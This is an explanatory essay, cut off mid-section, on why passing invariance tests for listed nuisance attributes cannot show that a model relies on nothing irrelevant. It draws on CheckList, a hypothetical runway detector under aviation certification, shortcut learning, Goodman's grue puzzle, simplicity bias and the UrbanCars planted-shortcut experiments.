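# Why passing invariance tests on chosen attributes leaves untested features open

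## What an invariance test shows and what a certifier needs to know

An invariance test checks whether a machine-learning model's output stays the same when an assessor changes something in the input that should not matter. For example, a program that rates the mood of customer messages should give a complaint about a flight to Denver the same rating as an otherwise identical complaint about a flight to San Jose. If the ratings differ, the city name is affecting the rating when it should not. The method works on images as well as text, needs no access to the inside of the model, and gives a result that a non-specialist can understand.

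Certifiers decide whether a safety-critical product may enter service. They care about invariance tests because they want to know what a model's output depends on. A model can pass on every attribute its assessors listed and still depend on one they left out. The value of a set of passes therefore depends on what a pass establishes and what the certifier needs to know.

### How assessors run the test

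In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a form of the invariance test that language researchers still use, as part of a method and software tool named CheckList. They adapted it from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is hard to state. The tester may not know the right answer for either of two inputs, but knows how the two answers should relate.

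The assessor first chooses an attribute to vary. In one of CheckList's tests for sentiment models, which rate text as positive, negative or neutral, the attribute was the place a message mentions. The assessor then chooses base inputs, the originals to be altered. Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets to airlines, which needed no labels because the test compares the model's two predictions with each other, not with a right answer. They replaced one place name with another (Cuba with Canada, say), left the other words alone, and had the model rate both versions. The assessor also needs a pass rule, because a model's scores shift a little with almost any edit. In CheckList, a pair counted as a failure only if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

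By that rule, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the location swaps in late 2019, Amazon's failed 14.8% and Microsoft's failed 7.0%. Adding a random web address or user handle changed 24.8% of Amazon's predictions. A stricter or looser rule would have given different figures for the same models, so a pass rate means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

Those services are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models, and Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, apply the idea to images. They use an image generator to alter one visual attribute at a time, such as the eyebrows in a test of a model that detects glasses, and record how much the model's score changes. It is hard to change only one thing in an image,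 which is mostly not a problem with place names. Chen and colleagues concede that their generator cannot separate attributes perfectly, so adding glasses to a face may also alter the nearby shading or eyebrows.

### Twelve passes for a runway detector

A camera-based runway detector can serve as an example. This one is invented, but similar systems appear in the literature. A camera on an aircraft photographs the ground during the approach, and a neural network draws a box around the runway. A second stage finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a third works out the aircraft's position from them. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes this three-stage design and supplies about 110,000 synthetic images for training and testing the first stage. It also defines an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Its domain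 covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the landing threshold, within three degrees to either side, in good weather, at runways with the striped threshold marking.

Suppose the invented detector has a somewhat wider domain that includes rain, and that its assessors list twelve attributes that should make no difference to where the box goes:

- brightness, contrast, camera noise, blur and image compression;
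- rain, haze, time of day and season;
- pavement colour, wear of the runway markings, and vehicles on the taxiways.

They make ten changed versions of each of 2,000 base images for each attribute, for a total of 240,000 comparisons. A pair fails if the detector loses the runway or if any edge of the box moves by more than two pixels, and no pair fails. The strict limit is reasonable, since Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), who work on the corner-finding stage, warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that corner errors above two pixels can throw the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

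The assessors now know that, for these 2,000 images, changing any one of the twelve attributes by the amounts they used moved the output by no more than the tolerance. Extending this result to other images requires a sampling argument. The result does not cover combinations of changes, such as rain at dusk on worn paint, and it applies to real rain only if software-added rain affects the network in the same way. It also does not show that the detector is accurate. A program that drew the same box in the middle of every frame would pass all 240,000 comparisons, so the assessors also need accuracy results.

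The test's most important limit comes from its design. To learn about rain, the assessors hold everything else in the picture fixed. Any other feature the detector may be using is the same in both versions, so it cannot make the outputs differ.

Published assessments have the same limitation. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used formal verification, which replaces trial edits with mathematical proof, to examine a network that classifies objects on runways. They found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Proof gives stronger guarantees than testing, but theirs covered only noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations of the three, because those were the attributes they specified.

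Rendering style is one candidate for a thirteenth attribute. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven runway detectors that differed only in where their training images came from. The detector trained solely on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on every other source, which they attributed to overfitting to the simulator's runway models and textures. The sources differ in many ways at once, so the experiment shows that the detector depends on at least one of those differences but doesn't identify which. An assessor thinking about weather and light might well leave rendering style off the list, and the particular texture feature that matters may not have a name.

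The source of the list also deserves some suspicion. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 practitioners to write simple tests for a language model. Those who worked without suggestions covered 3.2 kinds of ability on average, while those who got a short list of abilities to consider covered 7.5. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services used CheckList on its own product and found many unknown bugs, even though it had already tested the product extensively. The team also thought of tests that CheckList's inventors had not, such as whether the model could detect the sentiment in a hashtag like "#IHateYou". Ribeiro and colleagues call their list "not exhaustive".

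### Features, reliance and shortcuts

A feature, in the broad sense, is any property that a computer could calculate from an input, whether or not people have a word for it. Examples include the average brightness of a photograph and the ratio of blue to green in its ninth column of pixels. Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for properties that people can interpret and a generator can control. This narrower definition suits the builders of a testing tool, but it leaves out the features that nobody would think to list.

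A nuisance feature is one that should make no difference to the correct output for the task. Chen and colleagues, who say "task-irrelevant", supply notation that makes this exact. Let *x* and *x′* be two inputs that differ only in the feature *φ*. Then *φ* is a nuisance feature if

label(*x*) = label(*x′*) for **every** such pair.

The model relies on *φ* if changing it, with the task-relevant content held fixed, changes the output beyond a set tolerance *τ*. With *F* for the model's score, that means

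|*F*(*x′*) − *F*(*x*)| > *τ* for **some** such pair.

Chen and colleagues call a nuisance feature spurious if the model relies on it. A model is invariant to a feature if its output stays the same for every pair of inputs that differ only in that feature, and it relies on the feature if its output changes for some pair. One such change proves reliance, so a failed invariance test is conclusive, provided the edit changed nothing else relevant. A pass shows only that the output stayed the same for the pairs the assessor tried.

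Why would a model rely on a nuisance feature at all? Usually because the feature went along with the right answer in the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules, the mappings from input to output that a model might learn, into nested groups:

1. All possible rules. Most are useless, like answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel.
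2. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these merely overfit and go wrong on new images of the same kind.
3. Rules that also work on new data from the same source. Shortcuts belong to this group.
4. The intended rule, which goes on working when the data change in ways that break incidental correlations.

A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when a correlation in that data breaks. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answers on test pictures with the same layout, so no number of such pictures can show which rule a network uses. The simple network that the researchers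 trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer.

Suppose an assessor tests this network for invariance to size. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising size exposes a rule that counts pixels. It does not expose a rule that uses location, since a large star and a small star at the top right get the same answer. If size were the only attribute tested, the network would pass while ignoring shape.

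The classification is also hard to use for certifying a model in advance, because someone must first obtain data in which the correlation breaks to tell the third group from the fourth. Test accuracy does not help distinguish them, because one training procedure can return many models that have equal test accuracy but behave differently elsewhere, a condition known as underspecification.

### Why certifiers ask about unintended functionality

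Civil aviation shows most clearly what a certifier wants, because its software rules state the aim outright and predate the recent rise of machine learning. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must show that a program satisfies its requirements and must provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", meaning behaviour that no requirement specifies. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, summarises the two aims as showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else".

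Engineers have a workable method for checking this in conventional software. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) describe its two steps in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. Testers first write tests that cover the requirements. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) requires them to work from the requirements alone, without looking at the program's internal structure. Testers then run those tests and record which parts of the code executed, a record called structural coverage. The simplest measure counts statements. A stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage, also requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

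Suppose a hand-written landing program contains a leftover branch that reuses the previous frame's box whenever the clock reads exactly midnight. No requirement mentions midnight, so no requirements-based test sets the clock to it, and the branch never runs during testing. The coverage report lists the branch as unexecuted, so an engineer can find it without having thought of midnight beforehand. The engineer then works out whether a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code should not be there.

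This falls short of proof, because a line that every test executes can still contain a formula that goes wrong for one rare combination of numbers. The method gives confidence because programmers write behaviour in separate pieces and have to account for each one. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes this rule as traceability in both directions, from requirements to code and back, so that developers can justify every line.

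A neural network does not come in pieces of that kind. Its program is mostly a simple sequence of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour sits in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Imagine a very small runway detector that computes

score = *w*₁ × (edge contrast) + *w*₂ × (threshold stripes) + *w*₃ × (brightness of the top left corner).

If *w*₃ is not close to zero, the detector relies on something irrelevant. The computer evaluates all three terms for every image, so any single test executes all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test case can give 100% structural coverage of a neural network. Full coverage therefore doesn't show the certifier whether *w*₃ is close to zero. With only three weights, the certifier could check them directly, but Dmitriev and colleagues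 regard it as practically impossible to trace the weights of a real network to particular functions. They work out a route to approval for Level D software, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety, where several of the troublesome objectives do not apply.

The other half of the method is also hard to apply, because behaviour is "unintended" only relative to a statement of what developers intended. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the equivalent standard for cars, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out that a training set used in place of a specification is necessarily incomplete. They doubt that anyone could fully specify what it takes to recognise a pedestrian. Likewise, a requirement to "find the runway" does not specify which features the network should use. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that unintended behaviour in learned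 systems may emerge from the training data, with no identifiable piece of code behind it. According to Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Europe's aviation regulator EASA has listed the lack of a guarantee against "unintended function" among the main challenges for its guidance.

Some researchers have proposed coverage measures that count the activity of neurons instead of lines of code. Invariance tests are another natural candidate to replace structural coverage, since they check directly whether the output changes with something that should not matter. But engineers start an invariance test from an attribute somebody has already thought of, whereas with structural coverage they start from the code and find behaviour nobody had considered.

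Looking inside the network recovers only some of the missing information. Valentin and colleagues broke the internal representation of their runway model into 512 recurring components. They classed a component as content if it was active at similar rates in images from four different sources, and as style if its activity varied between sources. About 82% of the output layer's weight fell on content and 18% on style, a split that no black-box test could have measured. But the sorting rule is itself a check for invariance to one listed attribute, the image source, so a component that tracks something irrelevant but common to all four sources would count as content. The cutoff is also the median, so half of the components count as content in any network. A second model, trained from scratch, placed nearly the same share of weight on content (80%), but its typical error was much larger, at 3.2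 pixels against 1.9.

Another objection is that the certifier does not need to clear the network. Cofer's slides propose surrounding it with monitors that slow or stop the aircraft when something looks wrong. In one demonstration, his team trained a taxiing network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Where this works, unexpected behavior in the network matters much less. The approach requires monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer notes that building them could be a problem.

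### Two claims to keep apart

After 240,000 passes, the runway detector's assessors might write either of two claims in the certificate. The first is "invariant to these attributes", meaning that changing any one of the twelve within its tested range does not move the output beyond the tolerance. With a suitable argument about how they chose the base images, they could extend this claim from the 2,000 photographs to the detector's normal use.

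The other is "relies on nothing irrelevant": no change to any nuisance feature, named or unnamed, moves the output beyond the tolerance. This is much closer to what "and nothing else" means in aviation, and people do ask for it. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), vision systems face many unknowns that engineers cannot practically model, and the software has to be robust to changes in any of them.

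The assessors need another premise to get from the first claim to the second. It could be that the twelve attributes include every nuisance feature the detector might use, or that a detector that ignores these twelve will also ignore the others. The 240,000 comparisons establish neither, because the assessors changed only the listed attributes.

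## The logical argument that no list of nuisance features is complete

A short argument explains why the runway detector's 240,000 passes do not establish that it relies on nothing irrelevant:

1. A passed invariance test constrains a model's output only on the pairs of inputs that the assessors compared.
2. Whatever finite list of attributes they test, at least one nuisance feature remains that no test varies on purpose.
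3. Some possible model gives the right answers on the test data, passes every test on the list, and relies on that remaining feature.
4. Therefore, passing every test on the list does not entail that a model relies on nothing irrelevant.

The conclusion concerns only what follows logically from passing the tests. Whether the detector *probably* relies on something irrelevant is a separate question that depends on how training works, and the two are easy to confuse.

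The premise about compared pairs follows from how the test works, but an edit usually changes more than its name suggests. Suppose the assessors brighten a photograph by multiplying every pixel value by 1.2. The ratio of blue to green in the ninth column stays the same, so the test can't detect whether a model uses this ratio. If they instead add 20 to every value, the ratio usually changes, so they test it unintentionally. A suite therefore tests some unlisted features by accident, but the assessors don't know which.

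### A world with ten inputs

The other premises are easier to check in a small example where each input is ten binary digits, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, and the correct output is a copy of *x*₁. The other nine digits are nuisances. The assessors list four of them, *x*₂ to *x*₅, and flip each of the four in every one of the 1,024 possible inputs, which is far more thorough than any test they could run in real life. A model passes if its output never changes.

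A model in this world is a table with a 0 or a 1 for each of the 1,024 inputs, so there are 2^1024 possible models. A model that passes gives the same answer for all values of *x*₂ to *x*₅, so its table needs only 64 rows, one for each setting of *x*₁ and the five unlisted digits. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so 2^64 models pass, or about 18 billion billion. Only four of them depend on nothing but *x*₁. These copy it, reverse it, always answer 0, or always answer 1.

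| Nuisance digits listed (of 9) | Models that pass | Passing models that rely on an unlisted digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^1024 | 2^1024 − 4 |
| 4 | 2^64 | 2^64 − 4 |
| 6 | 65,536 | 65,532 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 |

The four tests eliminate all but one in 2^960 of the possible models. Each further digit added to the list reduces the number of remaining models to its square root. But even with eight of the nine nuisances listed, 12 of the 16 remaining models rely on the ninth.

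Accuracy tests remove more models, because every labelled example fixes one row of the table. But if *x*₆ equals *x*₁ in all the data collected so far, the examples can fix at most 32 of the 64 rows. About 4.3 billion models remain that are perfectly accurate on the data and invariant to the listed digits. One of them copies *x*₆ and ignores *x*₁, which satisfies the premise that some accurate, passing model relies on an unlisted feature.

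### Features are functions of the input

In the ten-digit world, a list of all nine nuisance digits is complete because the relevant content has a digit of its own. A photograph has no pixels reserved for the runway, so the assessors can't list the irrelevant pixels and flip them. They have to list properties computed from many pixels, such as haze or brightness.

There are far more nuisance features than pixels. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) counts every function of the input as a feature. Under this definition, an input of ten binary digits has 2^1024 yes-or-no features, as many as there are yes-or-no models, because each model is itself a function of the input. Nine of the digits are irrelevant, and 2^512 of the features use only those nine.

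Most of these features look absurd, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which features are natural enough for an assessor to list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his puzzle using the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. One can define infinitely many predicates like this.

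Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the time in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. Speakers of a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and otherwise bleen. Goodman argued that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions.

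That is a reasonable account of why "rain" and "haze" appear on an assessor's list. But it gives no reason to expect a runway detector's features to match those words, because training adjusted the detector's weights to fit pixels and bounding boxes, and the history of the words played no part in that.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the grue emerald and a puzzle of his own, the ugly duckling. The puzzle compares two swans and a duckling, counting every possible grouping of the three birds as a property. There are eight groupings, including the empty one. Any two birds are either both in or both out of exactly four of them, so the duckling has as much in common with a swan as the swans have with each other. The same holds for any number of objects, so all pairs of different things are equally alike unless we first decide which properties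 count.

By the theorem, any two different ten-digit inputs disagree on exactly half of the 2^1024 yes-or-no features, so flipping *x*₂ alone changes as many features (2^1023) as flipping all ten digits. In an invariance test, "change one attribute and hold the rest fixed" therefore has a meaning only after somebody has chosen what counts as an attribute.

A standard philosophical reply, which Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, traces to David Lewis, distinguishes abundant properties from sparse ones. There is an abundant property for every class of things, however arbitrary. Sparse properties are the few that make things alike. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this does not make them similar. If only sparse properties matter, the list of nuisance features might be short.

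Philosophers expect sparse properties both to make things really alike and to be the ones that figure in causes, and Blumson is sympathetic to the view that no single notion can fill every role they have given it. This is a practical worry for a certifier, because a faint tint that one camera leaves in the ninth column of its pictures is unlikely to be a property that makes things really alike, but it could still cause a network to change its output.

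### When two attributes act together

Even when a list contains exactly the right attributes, the tests can miss a model's reliance on them. Imagine a detector that finds the runway in daytime rain and on a clear dusk, but loses it when it rains at dusk. The assessors start from clear daytime photographs and change one attribute at a time. The output stays the same when they add rain, and again when they turn day into dusk. The detector passes both tests because neither includes rain at dusk.

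Twelve attributes that are each present or absent can be combined in 4,096 ways. Tests that change one attribute at a time from a clean base input cover 13 of these combinations, the base input and the twelve single changes.

More varied base images would have exposed this detector's fault. If a photograph contains rain, changing it from day to dusk reveals the problem. Suppose each attribute is present in 10% of the 2,000 base images, independently of the others. Then about 380 images contain rain, dusk or both, and any of them would reveal the fault. For a fault that needs three particular attributes together, a revealing base image must contain at least two of them, and about 56 do. For a fault that needs five, it must contain at least four, and the expected number of such images is just below one.

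If assessors could test every input, the difficulty would disappear, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the listed attributes and let *r* stand for everything else in the input. Assume that every combination of values is a possible input, which mathematicians call a full product domain. Assume also that changing any one attribute, at any input whatever, leaves the output *F* the same. Now take a second input with the same *r* and attributes *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, and turn the first into the second one attribute at a time:

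*F*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, *r*) = *F*(*b*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, *r*) = *F*(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *a*ₙ, *r*) = … = *F*(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ, *r*)

Every step changes one attribute of an input in the domain, so every equals sign holds by assumption. The model is therefore also invariant to any joint change. In the rain-and-dusk example, the assumption fails at rainy daytime photographs, and the assessors missed this because they never sampled such photographs as base inputs.

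Real tests differ from the proof in two ways. First, they allow a tolerance, and tolerances add up along the chain of changes. If each of twelve changes may move an edge of the box by two pixels, all twelve together may move it by 24, even if every single-attribute test would pass at every input. Second, real domains often lack some combinations of attribute values. Suppose every summer picture in the domain shows leafy trees and every winter picture shows bare ones. Changing only the season or only the leaves gives a picture outside the domain. A detector could then behave differently in summer and winter and still pass every single-attribute test that stays inside the domain.

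The proof also leaves the original problem where it was, since the unlisted features are all inside *r*.

### A finite list, in principle

A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different pictures, and those pictures have only a finite number of yes-or-no features. A finite list could in principle include every such feature, so the premise that every finite list leaves something out is, strictly speaking, false.

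For some systems, this objection is correct. A controller that reads three sensors, each reporting one of 256 values, has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a computer can run all of them. The assessors would then have the model's whole input-output table and would not need a list of attributes. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses a somewhat larger example, a network that adds two four-digit numbers. There are about 10^430,100,828 possible ways to assign sums to problems, far too many to enumerate, but only 100 million addition problems, so an assessor could try every one. Whether this kind of testing is feasible depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of possible functions, because running every input once shows which function the network computes.

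There are also too many possible images to test them all. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 forms, and for a one-megapixel colour photograph, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Most of these are static that no camera on an approach would record, so the operational design domain excludes nearly all of them, but far too many remain to test. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that every list people could actually write down and test leaves something out, which is still enough to support the conclusion about the runway detector.

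### What training prefers

The more serious objection is that most features may not matter, even if nobody can list them all, because training does not pick models at random. A good deal of evidence supports this objection.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a world much like the ten-digit one, with seven binary inputs, 128 rows and 2^128 possible functions. They trained networks on 64 of the rows and tested them on the other 64. Such a training set is fitted perfectly by 2^64 functions, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing on the test rows. The trained networks did far better whenever the target function was simple, meaning that its table of answers compressed well. When the researchers weakened the preference for simple functions by changing the starting weights, the networks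 got worse at those same targets, which is good evidence that the preference explained their earlier success. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the version published in 2025, describes the preference as exactly cancelling the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that, in general, we can't infer what training produces from the number of bad functions. If we could, the addition network, which had seen only 992 problems, should have failed on nearly all the others, but it generalised. The essay also cites work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data perfectly and do little better than chance on new data. Such networks are often close to the good ones in the space of possible weights, but ordinary training does not produce them.

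This is a sound reply to the inference that a passing model is almost certainly bad because 2^64 models pass and only four are clean. The argument at the start of this section does not depend on that inference. It requires only that at least one accurate model pass the tests while relying on an unlisted feature. Still, a certifier will reasonably want to know whether training ever produces such models.

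Even if training strongly prefers simple functions, and nearly all of the 2^64 survivors in the ten-digit world are too complicated, six of those left each copy a single digit. One copies *x*₁, and the others copy the five unlisted digits. All six are equally simple, so if *x*₆ always equals *x*₁ in the training data, a preference for simplicity does not favour the function that copies *x*₁ over the one that copies *x*₆. The few remaining candidates therefore still include the kind of model that the assessors were worried about.

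Real networks also do not reliably prefer the more predictive feature, contrary to the objection's claim that they favor features that are simple and strongly predictive. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They built datasets with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then made the shortcut more available by scaling it up in the input. With enough scaling, networks preferred the shortcut to the core feature. Linear models stayed close to the best possible balance between the two features, but adding a single hidden layer of standard nonlinear units produced a bias toward the more available one, and more layers strengthened it.

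In one version with pictures, a standard vision network relied more on the colour of a larger circle than on the colour of a smaller square, even though the square's colour predicted the label better. This should worry the runway assessors, because in a photograph taken from 6,000 metres away, the surrounding ground covers many more pixels than the runway does.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks mathematically and found that the features a network favours keep a large influence on its output after training. Experiments with a small nonlinear network and a standard vision network gave results consistent with this. The "features" in their analysis are eigenfunctions, mathematical patterns derived from how the network learns, and they may not correspond to anything with a name. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a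 mechanism that could weaken the preference for a shortcut. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it produce little training signal, and the few that contradict it can then dominate learning, at least in capable models. This requires training data that contain such contradicting examples.

A network can also rely on many features rather than a few. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on texture relied either on a few low-frequency patterns (broad, gradual changes across the image) or on many high-frequency ones (fine detail). They tended to use the low-frequency patterns even when the fine detail predicted better. When a network does rely on fine detail, an assessor faces many small cues, few of which anyone would think to list.

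Simplicity at least seems to protect against elaborate cues, and it does, up to a point that depends on the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. The cost of using a rule *p* on *N* training examples is

total cost = *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D*(*p*) is the average number of bits per example wasted because the rule predicts imperfectly. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total. Say, with invented numbers, that a colour shortcut costs 100 bits and wastes 0.5 per example, the intended rule costs 2,100 and wastes 0.1, and an elaborate rule based on watermarks costs 50,100 and wastes nothing. The learner uses colour up to 5,000 examples, the intended rule from there to 480,000, and the watermarks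 after that.

Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where the digit's shape was the intended cue and its colour an easy shortcut. For the elaborate cue, they hid one of a set of patterns in the rightmost column of pixels. Networks switched cues at close to the predicted amounts of data (a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations), though more gradually than predicted. With enough data, the networks relied on the hidden patterns instead of the digit's shape.

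This is a small, artificial task with cleanly separated cues, and the researchers say that real tasks will be messier. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a bigger training set solves the problem. More data first eliminates the crude shortcuts that an assessor might have listed, but later allows the model to learn intricate ones that probably nobody would have listed.

Models may also learn rules that combine several inputs, although these can be very hard to learn. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that when all inputs are equally likely, the number of examples needed to learn a rule that depends on *k* of *d* binary inputs grows, in the worst case, roughly as *d*^(*k*−1). For six inputs out of a hundred, that is on the order of ten billion. But when each input leans towards one value by a randomly chosen amount, around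 *d*² examples suffice for any such rule, or ten thousand in the same case. Real data are rarely balanced, so a certifier should not count on such rules being too hard to learn.

Using simplicity as a safeguard would also require an agreed measure of simplicity, which doesn't exist. Paren lists several competing definitions, including how few straight pieces the decision boundary needs, how slowly the function varies, and how small a network can learn it, though he expects most of them to agree in practice. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) adds that researchers have no unified definition of a shortcut either, and that any definition has to compare features with one another, which is Watanabe's problem in a practical setting.

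Which features a network learns also depends on its design. In Paren's experiments, the label depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input digits was odd or even, a rule that gets harder as the input gets longer. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, coped better with noisy features but struggled to learn complicated ones. Simpler multilayer networks did the reverse, and kept improving with more data. Under a fixed training budget, giving a transformer more distinct examples sometimes made it worse, because it learned more slowly. The steady shift towards complicated cues that the compression account predicts may therefore stall in practice. The two kinds of network differed in size and training settings, so the comparison is rough. If it holds up, an assessor can't assume that features too complicated to matter for one design are also too complicated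 to matter for another.

A simple solution can be a sign that a network has learned a shortcut. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained used the digit and ignored the vehicle, so an assessor who tested only the vehicle's attributes would have recorded only passes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades probably relies on something superficial. Its researchers trained a deliberately small network on the same data and treated its success as a warning of a shortcut. A runway team could run that check without a list of attributes, but it would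 still have to identify the shortcut.

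## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant shortcuts to measure a model's reliance on an unlisted feature and to score automated auditing tools. They assemble images from parts, make some irrelevant parts match the label in training, and leave one of those parts off the list of features they correct or test for. The omitted part stands in for a feature nobody thought of, though the researchers know about it.

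### Two cues in UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of this kind called UrbanCars. It was still in use in October 2026, when *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reported results on it. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to the right. The model has to say whether the car is an urban type (such as a sedan) or a country type (such as a truck). The scene might be an alley or a forest road, and the object a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each of these two cues matches the car's type 95% of the time, independently of the other, which gives four groups:

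- both cues match: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pictures;
- only the background misleads: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%;
- only the object misleads: 4.75%;
- both mislead: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 training pictures.

The test set has equal numbers of each combination, so accuracy can be measured even on those that are rare in training. Li and colleagues average the accuracy over the four groups, weighted by their training frequencies. They then report three gaps between this average and the accuracy when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are.

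ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. In that last group it was right about 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly relying on the surroundings.

Li and colleagues then tried existing methods for correcting shortcuts. Some need labels saying which cue each training picture contains. In the trials most relevant to a certifier, the researchers labelled only one cue, as if the other were unknown. The table includes their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, and one that needs labels, subsampling, which discards pictures until every combination of car type and labelled cue is equally common.

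| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling, background labelled | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling, object labelled | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, both labelled | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When only the object was labelled, the network did slightly better than its average on images where the object was misleading, so an assessor who tested only the object would have found nothing wrong. But the background gap was 60.2 points, almost four times its size under ordinary training.

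Balancing on one cue leaves only about 800 pictures, and discarding so much data could itself do harm. But two methods that keep all the data also widened the gap for the unlabelled cue, by factors of 2.0 to 2.4. A method that retrains only the network's last layer widened it by a factor of about 1.2. These gaps are a cruder measure than an invariance test because they compare averages over groups of pictures, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

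Methods that need no cue labels had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, uses a briefly trained network to infer which pictures contain a misleading cue. After one pass through the data, the network's inferences agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were just over 70%. Using the network from the first pass cut the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. With the network from the second pass, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8. When the network's training stopped therefore largely determined which shortcut remained.

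### Why the other gap widens

Li and colleagues describe these results as a model increasing its reliance on the other cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an explanation in which the reliance can stay the same. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each cue adds to the score for the right answer when it matches the label and subtracts from it when it misleads:

score = *s*(relevant content) + sum of *s* over matching cues − sum of *s* over misleading cues

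The model answers correctly if the score is above zero. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, a feature's *s* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the feature indicates the right label in training. A cue that is right 95% of the time has an *s* of ln 19, or 2.94. If the car's shape is right 90% of the time, its *s* is 2.20.

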